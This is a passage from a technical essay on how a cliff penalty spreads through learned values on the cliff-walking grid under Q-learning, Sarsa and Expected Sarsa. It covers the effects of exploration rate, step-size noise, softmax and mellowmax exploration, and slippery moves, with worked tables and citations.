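The sum runs over the non-fatal actions b, and s′_b is the state that b leads to. Multiplying both sides by −C gives the equation that the penalty parts satisfy at the fixed point of the expectation backup. For γ below 1, the shrinking argument used for Q-learning shows that this equation has only one solution. For γ = 1, it has only one solution if the behaviour is certain to end the episode eventually. An ε-greedy agent on this board is certain to end the episode, because from any cell a short run of exploratory moves can take it to the goal or over the cliff.

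The same formula applies to the max backup, with greedy behaviour substituted. On the cliff grid a greedy agent never falls, so F(s) is zero in every cell, and multiplying it by a larger C has no effect. Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm also evaluates greedy behaviour. The risks it learns in their test grid come from the environment, which sends 21% of moves in the wrong direction, and not from exploration.

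With an expectation backup, the penalty C affects every cell's value, because an ε-greedy agent has some chance of falling from any cell. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, raising C from 100 to 100,000 makes the penalty part of each value a thousand times larger.

### How exploration lets the penalty in

In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019) write the expectation backup for ε-greedy behaviour as a mixture. The highest Q-value in the next state, which Q-learning uses, gets weight 1 − ε, and the plain average of all the Q-values there gets weight ε. In the first worked example, the edge cell had Q-values of −5, −7, −7 and −113. The penalty affects only the plain average, which is −33. The highest value is still −5, so the cell is worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−33) = −7.8, as before.

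They also define a state's danger as the loss from making one random move there and acting optimally afterwards. The loss is large where a random move does damage that the agent can't undo, as in their example of falling off a cliff. In the edge cell above, the loss is 33 − 5 = 28 points. Multiplying it by ε gives the 2.8 points by which the average fell short of the maximum.

Because F(s) depends on behaviour, the same place can look safe or dangerous depending on what the agent does next. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem with simulated robots in *Learning to be Safe*, where they trained a separate neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate the discounted probability of failure using a sampled form of the equation for F(s). They warn that if the training data include the random behaviour from the start of learning, even a cautious action can look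 unsafe, because reckless actions follow it in the data. They therefore train the critic on behaviour that already avoids the actions it rates as too risky.

Keeping the probability separate also makes it visible. A penalty part of −20 could mean a 20% chance of losing 100 points or a 2% chance of losing 1,000, and you can't tell which from the value alone. Geibel and Wysotzki raise this as a drawback of handling danger through a large negative reward. Their algorithm stores the risk in its own table, then multiplies the ordinary value by a weight ξ and subtracts the risk. When both parts use the same discount factor, the best policies are the same as with a fixed penalty of 1/ξ, so a weight of 0.01 corresponds to a penalty of 100.

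### Along the intended route

An agent that walks the edge with ε = 0.1 has a 2.5% chance of falling at each edge cell. With C = 100, a single edge cell therefore contributes 0.025 × 100 = 2.5 points of expected penalty. If the agent has n edge cells still to pass, counting the one it is in, it survives with probability 0.975^n, so the expected penalty is 100 × (1 − 0.975^n).

| Edge cells still to pass | Chance of a fall | Penalty part of the cell's value |
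|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | −2.5 |
| 2 | 4.9% | −4.9 |
| 5 | 11.9% | −11.9 |
| 10 | 22.4% | −22.4 |

These figures are based on the same simplification as the earlier estimate of Q-learning's falls, that the agent makes one move in each edge cell. The total for ten cells is 22.4 rather than 25 because an agent that has fallen can't fall again. The last edge cell on the route adds 2.0 points to the first cell's total, since the agent has a 20% chance of falling before reaching it.

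Apart from this, the penalty passes back along the intended route undiminished, so a danger ten steps away counts as much as one directly ahead if the agent is heading there. The cell above the start is not an edge cell, but its greedy move leads to the first one, so nearly all of the 22.4 carries back to it. A detour reduces the return by far less than that, so an agent that learns from these values soon changes its route, which also changes its probabilities of falling.

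Discounting weakens the penalty with distance. With γ = 0.9, the ten edge cells together contribute 14.9 points instead of 22.4, and the last of them only 0.8. Srinivasan and colleagues use a discount factor to limit how far back a failure affects the critic's estimates. But discounting doesn't reduce the penalty part to zero anywhere. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a parallel result for a reward given when the system first arrives safely at a target set of states. For a fixed policy, the discounted value of that reward is positive in exactly the same states as the undiscounted value.

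### Away from the route

An agent walking one row above the edge cells falls only if it makes two exploratory moves, the first into an edge cell and the second over the cliff. If its greedy action in the edge cell is to climb back up, the second move has to come before it climbs. The chance of making both moves consecutively is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600. From the top row, a fall takes three consecutive exploratory moves, which have a chance of one in 64,000.

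| Row the agent walks along | Exploratory moves needed to fall | Penalty part per column | Penalty part for ten columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cells | 1 | −2.5 | −22.4 |
| One row higher | 2 | −0.06 | −0.6 |
| Top row | 3 | −0.0016 | −0.016 |

Each additional exploratory move needed for a fall multiplies the penalty by about p, which is 1/40 here. With ε = 0.3, p is 0.075, or about 1/13, so the penalty reaches further up the board. If the agent moved entirely at random, it would have no intended route, and the distinction between intended and exploratory moves would disappear.

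The table assumes that the agent corrects its mistakes. Suppose instead that after slipping into an edge cell, its greedy action is to keep moving right along the cliff. One slip then exposes it to every remaining edge cell. For an agent at the start of the row above the edge, the penalty part rises from about 0.6 to about 3.2 points, even though its intended route is the same. The penalty at a distance from the cliff therefore depends partly on what the agent has learned to do after a slip.

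The start is an exception because it borders the cliff. Its value includes a penalty of about 2.5 points for the risk of an immediate fall, even if the agent then walks along the top row.

### Why an action's own value leaves out the current slip

Q(s, a) takes action a as given, so exploration affects it only from the next step onwards. The penalty part of Q(s, a) is −C if a is fatal. Otherwise it is −CγF(s′), where s′ is the state that a leads to. The chance of slipping into a fatal action in s appears in V(s), which averages over the actions, but not in the Q-value of any harmless action there.

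From the last edge cell, moving right takes the agent to the cell above the goal, where one step down ends the episode successfully. The penalty contributes almost nothing to the Q-value of that move, but about −2.5 to the value of the edge cell. That −2.5 affects the Q-values of moves that lead into the edge cell, so it can influence the agent's choices only before it gets there. Jensen accordingly attributes Sarsa's distance from the cliff to the chance of stepping off it "from upcoming states".

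A sensible comparison of actions also requires this. Once the agent is in the edge cell, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping down on its next move whichever harmless action it prefers, so that risk gives it no reason to choose one of these actions over another.

Shani and colleagues compare this definition with a second one, in which a is the action the agent chooses before exploration can replace it. The action's value then includes the current slip. If we count only the risk on the next move, the penalty parts in an edge cell are as follows.

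| Action | If the agent takes it for certain | If the agent chooses it but may explore |
|---|---|---|
| Right, up or left | 0 | −2.5 |
| Down | −100 | −92.5 |

Choosing "down" is slightly less bad than taking it for certain because exploration sometimes replaces it with a harmless move. Shani and colleagues prove that, for the best policy under a given amount of exploration, the Q-value of choosing an action equals (1 − ε) times the Q-value of taking it for certain, plus an amount that is the same for every action in the state. In the table, that amount is −2.5. The same action is therefore always best under both kinds of Q-value.

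### When a fall restarts the episode

On the standard cliff grid, a fall sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode, so one episode can contain several penalties. The derivation is otherwise the same, and the penalty part is −C times the expected number of falls, with each fall discounted by how many steps ahead it is.

With γ = 1, an agent that falls with probability F on each attempt expects F / (1 − F) falls per episode. For the ten edge cells, this gives 0.29 falls, as in the earlier estimate, and the penalty part for the whole walk grows from 22.4 to 28.8 points. Even an agent with only the last edge cell ahead of it now loses 3.2 points instead of 2.5, because after a fall there it must pass the other nine again.

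The difference grows with exploration. At ε = 0.3, an agent that keeps to the edge has a 54% chance of falling on each attempt. If a fall ends the episode, the penalty part is 54 points, and it can never exceed 100. If a fall restarts the episode, the agent falls about 1.2 times on average, and the penalty part is 118 points.

Because a fall sends the agent back to the start, the value of a fatal action also depends on the start's value and, through it, on the rest of the board. Stepping down from an edge cell is worth −100 plus the value of the start, for a total of −113 under Q-learning. For an agent that keeps walking the edge at ε = 0.1, the start is worth between −45 and −50, so an expectation backup values the same action at −145 to −150. This lower value includes the risk of falling on the next attempt as well as the steps of the walk.

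In a world that never ends, the penalty can even lower the value of an action that succeeds. The textbook chapter *13.7 On-Policy Learning* gives the learned values for a world of six states. The slides for UBC's *Intelligent Systems (AI-2)* (2021) describe this world in more detail. If the agent hits the wall in state s2, it loses 100 points and stays where it is. If it moves left in s4, it earns 10 points and returns to the first state, s0. The "careful up" move never goes sideways, but the agent loses 1 point each time it uses it.

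| Action | Q-learning | Sarsa, 10% exploration | Sarsa, 20% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up in s0 | 23.28 | 13.95 | 7.90 |
| Right in s0 | 19.48 | 13.04 | 9.27 |
| Careful up in s2 | 26.86 | 18.90 | 14.80 |
| Left in s4 | 30.95 | 22.47 | 18.09 |

Moving left in s4 collects the reward and hits nothing, yet the value of that move drops by more than 12 points at 20% exploration. This is partly because the agent then starts again from s0 and could hit the wall on each new trip. Exploratory moves also lower the value by delaying the next reward. In s0, going up leads towards s2 and loses more value than going right. At 20% exploration, the difference is large enough to make going right the better choice.

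## What does Expected Sarsa change if it averages over the same actions?

Sarsa and Expected Sarsa spread a penalty equally far on average, because Sarsa picks its next action with the same probabilities that Expected Sarsa uses as weights. Their individual updates differ, however. When the agent moves into an edge cell at ε = 0.1, Sarsa's target includes the full fall penalty one time in 40 and none of it otherwise, while Expected Sarsa's target includes one fortieth of the penalty every time.

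### One fixed point for both rules

Sarsa's target equals Expected Sarsa's on average if both rules start from the same Q-values and the agent explores in the same way, as in the first worked example. If Expected Sarsa leaves a table of Q-values unchanged on average, Sarsa therefore does too, so the two rules have the same fixed point. Van Hasselt (2011) says in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning* that the two targets also have the same bias, or average error, whichever policy's values we want to estimate.

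Van Seijen and colleagues proved that Sarsa and Expected Sarsa converge under the same conditions, which resemble those for Q-learning. In particular, the step sizes must shrink at a rate that makes their sum infinite but the sum of their squares finite. Singh and colleagues, who worked out the conditions for Sarsa, also cover agents that never stop exploring, provided they choose actions by the rank of their Q-values, as an ε-greedy agent does. Such an agent converges to the best policy that still explores in that way.

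Experiments on the cliff grid usually use a constant step size, which violates the requirement that step sizes shrink. Sarsa's estimates therefore keep fluctuating around the fixed point throughout training.

### How noisy is a single target?

On a deterministic board, the next action is the only thing that varies in Sarsa's target. The variance of the target, its average squared distance from its own mean, is then

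γ² [Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′, b)² − (Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′, b))²]

Van Hasselt shows that the variances of the two methods differ by the expression in brackets, averaged over the possible next states. This difference is large when the Q-values in the next state are far apart and the agent explores a lot. The Q-values in an edge cell are extremely far apart, since one of the four is more than 100 points below the others.

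If the environment is random too, both targets also vary with the state the agent lands in. *CMPUT 365* (2023), a worksheet for a University of Alberta course, asks students to show that Sarsa's target still varies at least as much as Expected Sarsa's, and gives the law of total variance as a hint. By that law, the variance of Sarsa's target equals the variance of Expected Sarsa's target plus the average variance that the choice of action adds once the next state is fixed. The added part can't be negative. On the cliff grid, each move leads to a single known cell, so all the variance in Sarsa's target comes from the choice of action.

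For the penalty part alone, the calculation takes one line. Suppose again that a fall ends the episode, that γ = 1, and that the only danger is on the next move. The edge cell then has a Q-value of −C for the fatal action, which the agent picks with probability p, and zero for the rest. The variance is pC² − p²C², and the standard deviation is its square root:

C × √(p(1 − p)) = 100 × √(0.025 × 0.975) ≈ 15.6

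With the full Q-values of the first worked example (−5, −7, −7 and −113), the standard deviation is 16.9, so the fatal action accounts for nearly all the noise.

Sarsa has to estimate an average penalty of 2.5 points here from targets whose noise is six times as large. Even an average over about 1,000 targets would typically be off by half a point. Expected Sarsa gets the 2.5 from a single update with α = 1, once its estimate for stepping down is correct. The agent still has to fall for that estimate to become correct, and it has to learn a separate estimate for each edge cell.

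The noise grows in proportion to C. With a penalty of 1,000, the average penalty rises to 25 points and the standard deviation to 156. An ordinary step still subtracts 1 point, so the noise grows relative to the small differences in length between routes. Less exploration reduces the noise but makes it larger relative to the average penalty. At ε = 0.01 and a penalty of 100, the average is 0.25 points and the standard deviation is 5 points, which is 20 times the average.

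### What a constant step size leaves behind

Each Sarsa update keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate and adds a share α of the new target. Write σ² for the variance of the target and v for the variance of the estimate. If the next cell's Q-values and the agent's behaviour stay fixed, v settles where one more update leaves it unchanged:

v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ²

The solution is v = ασ² / (2 − α). With α = 0.5, the variance of the estimate is a third of the target's, so the estimate's standard deviation is 15.6 / √3, or about 9 points. The table repeats this calculation for other step sizes and shows how quickly each one removes an old error.

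| Step size α | Noise left in Sarsa's estimate | Updates needed to remove 90% of an old error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 4 |
| 1 | 15.6 | 1 |

Sarsa can learn faster only by accepting more noise from the random choice of next action. Expected Sarsa averages over those actions, so on a deterministic board it has none of this noise and can use the last row of the table, where learning is fastest.

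The noise is also lopsided. Sarsa usually underestimates the danger slightly, but occasionally overestimates it many times over. With α = 0.5, its estimate for a move into an edge cell is usually close to the value it would have without any danger. When the agent picks the fatal action next, the estimate drops by about 50 points. The following updates shrink this drop to 25, 12.5 and 6.25.

### The step-size experiment on the cliff grid

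Van Seijen and colleagues compared the three methods in a cliff experiment at step sizes from 0.1 to 1, with ε = 0.1. Expected Sarsa had a higher average return than Sarsa at every step size, both over the first 100 episodes and over 100,000.

Over the first 100 episodes, Expected Sarsa did best with a step size of α = 1, and Sarsa did best with a lower value. Over 100,000 episodes, Expected Sarsa's average return was the same at every step size. Sarsa came close to that return only at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested, but at that step size it learned slowly at the start.

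At high step sizes, Sarsa's average return over 100,000 episodes was lower than over the first 100. Van Seijen and colleagues explain that Sarsa's Q-values diverge at these step sizes, so the policy deteriorates after initially improving on random behaviour.

The noise formula alone doesn't predict this divergence, since it gives a finite 15.6 points even at α = 1. But the formula assumes that the agent's behaviour stays fixed, and in a real run noisy estimates change which actions are greedy. The divergence could then come from a feedback loop in which a worse route leads to more falls, the falls lower the value of the start, and that lower value further lowers the target for the next fall.

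The step-size sweep in *Part 4* shows the same pattern. Expected Sarsa stays at −25 throughout, while Sarsa falls from −25 at α = 0.1 to −55 at 0.5 and −140 at 1. The numbers are suspiciously regular, as in the tutorial's other chart, so they add little to the 2009 result.

A newer experiment seems to give a different result. Kim and Laber (2026), in *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA*, found that both Q-learning and Sarsa stayed stable on the cliff grid up to a step size of about 1, and that performance dropped sharply only beyond it. Above 1, an update overshoots its target, which is a problem for any of these rules, with or without noise. But their Sarsa agent explored by a different rule, so the experiment doesn't test how an ε-greedy agent behaves at step sizes just below 1. They also found that, for a fixed number of updates, agents with small step sizes earned much less reward than those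 with larger ones. Their remedy is a modified update that automatically reduces the effective step size.

### Where averaging makes little difference

Expected Sarsa removes only the noise that comes from the agent's own choice of action. Van Hasselt, who also worked on the 2009 paper, calls it superior to Sarsa, though not always by much, and the margin is small in some of the thesis experiments.

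One experiment uses a small grid where every move before the goal gives a reward of +100 or −100 with equal probability. Over 1,000 training steps, Expected Sarsa earned an average of 4.45 per step and Sarsa 4.13. After 10,000 steps, Expected Sarsa's greedy policy earned 10.34 and Sarsa's 10.19, a difference well within the margin of error. Both algorithms' targets include the random reward in full, and averaging over actions doesn't reduce its variance.

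Another experiment uses a deterministic maze where bumping into an obstacle costs 2 points and reaching the goal earns 100. Expected Sarsa earned 6.08 points per step during training and Sarsa earned 6.04, again not a significant difference. The maze has no catastrophe, and the best-performing agents explored very little, so the actions they were likely to pick had similar values. In both experiments, the step size also shrank with each visit, which averages out much of Sarsa's noise over time.

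The cliff grid is nearly the opposite case. Its rewards and moves are deterministic, one action in each edge cell is far worse than the rest, and the agent picks that action at a constant rate. The large advantage that van Seijen and colleagues measured there therefore does not show how much Expected Sarsa gains on an ordinary task.

### Why do reported Sarsa routes differ?

Some reproductions of the cliff experiment end with a Sarsa route along the top row, and others with one just above the edge cells. The lower route has the higher value at the fixed point. Its remaining risk of a fall lowers the expected return by only about 0.6 points over ten columns. Moving up to the top row removes nearly all of this risk but adds two steps, which lower the return by 2 points. The top row also has a small advantage because an exploratory move up hits the wall there and wastes one step instead of two.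 Solving the fixed-point equations for the standard grid at ε = 0.1 accounts for all these effects and puts the lower route ahead by about 1 point. Sarsa without noise should therefore learn the lower, 15-step route rather than the 17-step route along the top row.

A lead of 1 point is small compared with Sarsa's noise, so noise is a likely cause of the longer detour. We infer this from the calculations here, not from a published finding, but we can trace how it would happen.

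Suppose an agent with α = 0.5 is about halfway along the lower detour when an exploratory move takes it down into an edge cell. If it then picks the fatal action, its estimate for the move down falls from about −13 to about −68. This happens in any given column about once in 1,600 crossings, so across ten columns it happens about once in 160.

The estimate of −68 stays in the table until the agent makes the same exploratory move again, on average 40 crossings later. When the agent picks that move, Sarsa uses the −68 in the target for the previous step, an ordinary, harmless step to the right along the detour. The estimate for that step drops from about −10 to about −39. Going up to the top row from the cell where that step began is worth about −11, so "up" becomes the greedy action there.

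The error then disappears slowly, because the agent must take the step to the right again to correct it, and it now does so only by exploring. From the top row, where the greedy action is to keep moving right, it needs one exploratory move to get down to that cell and another to go right. This happens on the order of once in a thousand crossings. Each visit removes half of the remaining error, so several thousand episodes may pass before the lower detour looks better again.

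If Sarsa instead overrates a dangerous move, the agent takes it often, so the estimate soon comes down. Noise therefore tends to push the route away from the cliff, even though Sarsa's target is correct on average for any given table of action values.

How far the same two events lower the estimate for moving right depends on the step size. With α = 0.1, they lower it by only about 1.6 points, roughly the gap between "right" and "up" in that cell. With α = 0.05, they lower it by less than half a point, and the agent stays on the lower detour unless several such events coincide. Two correct implementations of Sarsa could therefore learn different routes if they differ in step size, number of episodes or random seed.

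We could test this explanation by running Expected Sarsa on the same grid. It has the same fixed point as Sarsa but none of this noise, so at ε = 0.1 it should settle on the lower detour at every step size, including those where Sarsa ends up in the top row.

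## How large must the penalty or the exploration rate be before the route leaves the edge?

At ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the lower detour, one row above the edge cells, has a higher value than the edge route at the fixed point shared by Sarsa and Expected Sarsa. If the penalty or the exploration rate were small enough, the edge route would have the higher value. The two routes are equal when the expected loss from falling equals the loss from the detour's extra steps.

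### The crossover formula

Suppose the edge route passes n edge cells and the agent slips off each with probability p. Its chance of a fall is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The detour takes d extra steps, at one point each. The agent does better on the detour when

C × (1 − (1 − p)^n) > d

Solving for the penalty gives

C > d / (1 − (1 − p)^n)

The standard grid has n = 10 and d = 2. At ε = 0.1, p is 0.025 and the chance of a fall is 0.224, so the route leaves the edge once C exceeds 2 / 0.224, or about 9. With C fixed at 100, the route leaves the edge once the chance of a fall exceeds 2%, which happens at p ≈ 0.002, or ε ≈ 0.008.

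| Exploration rate ε | Chance of a fall along the edge | Penalty above which the route moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 81 |
| 0.05 | 11.8% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 22.4% | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 40.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 54.1% | 3.7 |

When p is small, the chance of a fall is close to n × p, so the route leaves the edge roughly when n × p × C exceeds d. Doubling the penalty, the exploration rate or the length of the cliff then has about the same effect on the route. With two edge cells instead of ten, the penalty at ε = 0.1 would have to exceed about 40. Even if the agent is almost sure to fall, the penalty must still exceed d, because a detour of two steps isn't worth taking to avoid a loss smaller than 2.

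The agent makes this choice in the cell above the start, before it has entered any edge cell. If it later slips down into an edge cell, it must choose again between climbing back up and continuing right. Only the edge cells after the current one affect this second choice, because the risk of slipping on the next move is the same for every harmless action. With C = 20 and ε = 0.1, climbing back is worth the two extra steps if at least five more edge cells lie ahead. Nearer the goal, the agent does better to stay on the edge.

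### How far the formula can be trusted

The formula assumes that a fall ends the episode, ignores exploratory moves other than the fatal one, and treats the safer row as free of risk. The last assumption has little effect near the crossover. With C = 9 and ε = 0.1, the risk on that row lowers the expected return by about 0.06 points over ten columns.

The steps a fall saves or adds matter more. In the formula, C must stand for everything the agent loses by falling instead of walking on. In Jensen's version of the grid, an agent that falls loses 100 points and also misses the 50 points at the goal. If the goal gave no reward, a penalty of 9 would be too small to stop the agent from stepping off the cliff at once.

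On the standard grid, the agent has to repeat five or six steps on average after a fall and may fall again. At ε = 0.1, the edge route therefore loses about 0.29 × (C + 5.5) more points than it would without falls. This loss passes 2 points at a C between 1 and 2, so even a small penalty moves the route. At C = 100, the repeated steps are small compared with the penalty, so the crossover stays close to ε = 0.008.

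This correction is consistent with an experiment in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015), which trained Expected Sarsa on a cliff grid. The penalty was 1 for each step and 5 for a fall, which also returned the agent to the start. With ε = 0.1, the agent quickly learned to avoid the cliff, even though a penalty of 5 is below the simple formula's threshold of 9. Returning to the start makes a fall worse than the penalty of 5 alone. The discount factor of 0.95 also favours the detour, because its two extra steps come at the end of the trip and count for less.

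Other tasks have crossovers too, although the formula does not apply to them directly. In the six-state world of *On-Policy Learning*, linear interpolation between the published values for 10% and 20% exploration suggests that the agent switches from going up to going right at about 14%.

### What a larger penalty does to the route

Beyond the first crossover, a larger penalty can push the route further up. An agent one row above the edge needs two consecutive exploratory moves to fall, so its chance of a fall over ten columns is about 10 × p². Moving up one more row adds two steps. At ε = 0.1, the higher route is better once C exceeds about 320, or somewhat less if we count the slightly fewer steps wasted in the top row.

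On a taller grid, the same comparison applies to each further row. The thresholds below use the small-p approximation, so the first is 8 instead of 8.9. They also assume that the agent climbs straight back after a slip.

| The route moves | Penalty needed at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| From the edge to one row above it | 8 |
| From one row above to two | 320 |
| From two rows above to three | 12,800 |
| From three rows above to four | 512,000 |

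Under ε-greedy exploration, raising C always increases the expected penalty for being near the cliff, and a large enough C justifies any detour that reduces the chance of a fall. But each additional row of distance from the cliff requires a C 40 times larger than the one before, and on the standard grid the route can go no farther than the top row.

The first threshold matters most to a designer using Sarsa or Expected Sarsa. In the version where a fall ends the episode, raising C from just below to just above 9 cuts the chance of a fall along the cliff from 22% to about 0.6%. Raising ε past its threshold also moves the route, but it makes each remaining danger more likely. With Q-learning's max backup, no value of C changes the route on this grid.

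A designer can also vary the exploration rate by state. Shani and colleagues bound the value an agent loses by exploring, assuming it has learned the best policy for that amount of exploration. The bound is the largest product of a state's exploration rate and its danger, divided by 1 − γ. Reducing exploration only in the edge cells lowers the bound if those cells have the largest product. The bound is loose when the penalty C is large, because it grows in proportion to C, while an agent that can take a detour loses little more than the extra steps.

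### When exploration depends on the Q-values

So far the chance of a slip has not depended on the size of the penalty. An ε-greedy agent picks a fatal action as often as any other action that isn't the best. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of the same textbook chapter as the six-state example, presents this as a drawback and describes an alternative called softmax exploration. The agent picks each action with a probability that rises with its Q-value:

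π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b e^(Q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At a very high temperature the agent picks all actions about equally often, and as τ approaches zero it always picks the best one. Watkins was already using this rule in 1989, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe it as a common way to model choices by animals and people.

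At τ = 1, an agent picks an action worth two points less than the best one about 14% as often. In the edge cell of the first worked example, "up" and "left" are two points worse than "right", so the agent still tries them regularly. Stepping down is 108 points worse, so the agent picks it about e^(−108) times as often as "right", which is effectively never.

### Why a larger penalty can produce less caution

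Two actions are enough to show the effect on an expectation backup. Suppose a state has a safe action worth 0 and a fatal one worth −C. The softmax agent picks the fatal action with probability 1/(1 + e^(C/τ)), so the average falls short of the maximum by

expected loss = C / (1 + e^(C/τ))

Raising the penalty C makes the fatal action worse but less likely. At first the penalty grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak near C = 1.28τ, where the loss is about 0.28τ. Beyond that, the probability shrinks faster, and the loss falls towards zero.

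The table compares this with ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1. With two actions, the ε-greedy agent picks the fatal one with probability ε/2, or 5%, however large the penalty is.

| Penalty C | Chance of the fatal action, softmax with τ = 10 | Expected loss, softmax | Expected loss, ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 27% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 12.8 | 22% | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 12% | 2.4 | 1 |
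| 50 | 0.7% | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.005 | 5 |

For penalties below about 29, the softmax agent has more reason to avoid this state than the ε-greedy agent. At a penalty of 100, its expected loss is about a thousand times smaller than the ε-greedy agent's. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 to make the agent more careful multiplies the expected loss by ten under ε-greedy exploration but reduces it to almost nothing under softmax. The softmax agent may then walk along the hazard, though it will fall from there far less often.

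The Max-Boltzmann rule, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* credits to Wiering, combines the two rules. The agent acts greedily most of the time and uses softmax probabilities when it explores. In the two-action case, this multiplies the softmax loss by ε, so the loss still approaches zero as the penalty grows.

Q-learning converges to the same values under any of these rules because, as Mahajan and Seymour note, its target uses the value of the greedy action even when the agent chooses its actions by softmax.

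### Temperature and caution on a cliff grid

For a fixed penalty, raising the temperature always increases the expected loss. At τ = 34, the agent in the two-action example would pick a fatal action worth −100 about 5% of the time, matching the ε-greedy agent. But if two harmless actions differed in value by two points, it would pick the worse one 94% as often as the better one, so it would wander across the grid. An ε-greedy agent, by contrast, can take a fatal action 2.5% of the time and still follow its intended route on most moves.

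In a student's research diary, *Journal* (2004), softmax Sarsa agents on a small cliff grid generally learned safer routes as the temperature rose. When it rose too far, the agents explored too much to stick to a route, although their greedy actions still formed a good one. The route also changed during training. At τ = 40, after 200 episodes, the dangerous route looked best about 60% of the time and the route one square further from the edge about 32% of the time. After 400 episodes, the routes one and two squares from the edge were the most common, at 31% and 33%.

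The useful range of temperatures narrowed when the student moved from the small grid of 5 rows and 8 columns to a grid of 15 by 24 with obstacles and two goals. An agent at τ = 40 had found no good route after 12,500 trials. These results are informal, but they illustrate how a temperature high enough to make a disaster likely can disrupt ordinary navigation.

Caution under softmax can also be temporary. Suppose the estimate for a fatal action starts at 0, its true value is −100, and each fall moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining distance. With τ = 10, the estimate is −10 after one fall and −19 after two, and the expected loss peaks between those values. After ten falls the estimate is about −65, and the expected loss in the two-action example has dropped to 0.1. An expectation backup could make a hazard look worse after the first falls and then almost harmless again as the agent learns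 to avoid the fatal action.

### Does learning still settle?

The ε-greedy average can't change by more than the largest change in the state's Q-values, and the uniqueness argument for discounted fixed points relies on this. The softmax average can change by more, because changing the Q-values also changes their weights. In the two-action example with C = 2.4τ, slightly raising the safe action's value and lowering the fatal action's value by the same amount raises the average by 1.2 times that amount.

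*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) shows that this can prevent learning from settling. In its example, a task with two states and two actions, the softmax backup has two fixed points for a range of temperatures. With a constant step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.98, Sarsa's estimates moved back and forth between them. The example means that a softmax agent's learned caution need not have a single level, though it does not show that this happens on the cliff grid.

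Their alternative, mellowmax, also turns a state's Q-values into one number. It averages e^(ωQ) over the actions with equal weights, takes the logarithm and divides by ω, which corresponds to 1/τ. Lowering a Q-value never raises the result, so a larger penalty can't make a state look better. If a safe action is worth 0 and a fatal one −C, the state's value falls below 0 by an amount that grows with C and levels off at 0.69/ω. At ω = 0.1 (τ = 10), that limit is 6.9 points, while the softmax average is 0.005 below 0 at C = 100.

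To use mellowmax with Sarsa, Asadi and Littman adjust the temperature in each state so that the agent's average Q-value equals the mellowmax value. In the two-action example, the chance of the fatal action then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/C instead of exponentially. The expected loss therefore stays near its upper limit as the penalty grows, whereas with ε-greedy exploration it would grow without limit.

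Fox and colleagues use the same kind of average in G-learning, which penalizes the agent for departing from a default policy that picks all actions equally often. Near the cliff, the agent has to rule out moving down, which incurs this penalty, so it walks further away. On their cliff grid, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa, although G-learning is off-policy. They reduce the penalty for departing from the default as training goes on, so G-learning gradually turns into Q-learning and this penalty no longer makes its values favor routes further from the cliff.

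Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, add a similar charge for departing from a default policy to Sarsa with softmax exploration, but their default follows the agent's overall action frequencies. On the standard cliff grid with a penalty of 100, a larger charge led to simpler policies and lower returns. The policy still had to depart far from the default on the narrow safe path above the cliff, because mistakes there are penalized so heavily.

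## When does a penalty get past the maximum?

On the standard cliff grid, Q-learning keeps the penalty out of earlier values because the agent never slips, every cell has a harmless action, each backup covers a single move, and a table stores a separate value for every action. If one of these conditions fails, the penalty can spread further back even though the backup still takes a maximum. Noise in the estimates can instead hide a penalty that should spread.

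### Slippery ground

In a world with chance, the fixed point of Q-learning satisfies

Q(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The maximum applies only to the agent's next choice. Q-learning averages over what the world does with each choice, just as Sarsa does.

An agent is in an icy cell beside a drop, with safe ground on the other three sides. A fall carries a penalty of 100 points and ends the episode, and we ignore the penalty for ordinary steps. Whichever way the agent moves, it has a 10% chance of sliding over the drop. "Right", "up" and "left" are therefore worth −10 each, and "down", which goes over the drop, is worth −100. The maximum is −10, and the next backup passes this value to the action that led into the cell.

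| Value of the cell beside the drop | Firm ground | 10% chance of a slide |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0 | −10 |
| Expected Sarsa, ε = 0.1 | −2.5 | −12.25 |

The 10 points are the expected penalty that remains even when the agent chooses the best action. If stepping up cut the chance of a slide to 2%, the cell would pass back only 2 points. Raising C to 1,000 raises the 10 points to 100, so the proof that a larger penalty doesn't change earlier values in deterministic worlds doesn't apply here.

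If all ten edge cells of the cliff grid are icy in this way, a walk along the whole edge ends in a fall 65% of the time. Q-learning then takes the detour one row up at any penalty above about 3. With C = 100, an edge cell still passes back only 10 points, because an agent there can leave the edge on its next move.

The direction of the slides matters as much as their frequency. Gymnasium, a widely used software library, has a version of the grid called *Cliff Walking* with an optional slippery mode, in which the agent sometimes moves at right angles to the intended direction. In this mode, an agent that tries to move up from an edge cell can slide left or right, but never down. At the start, the agent can safely push left against the wall, staying where it is until a slide carries it up. These two moves let the agent reach the goal without any risk of falling, so the penalty is still avoidable.

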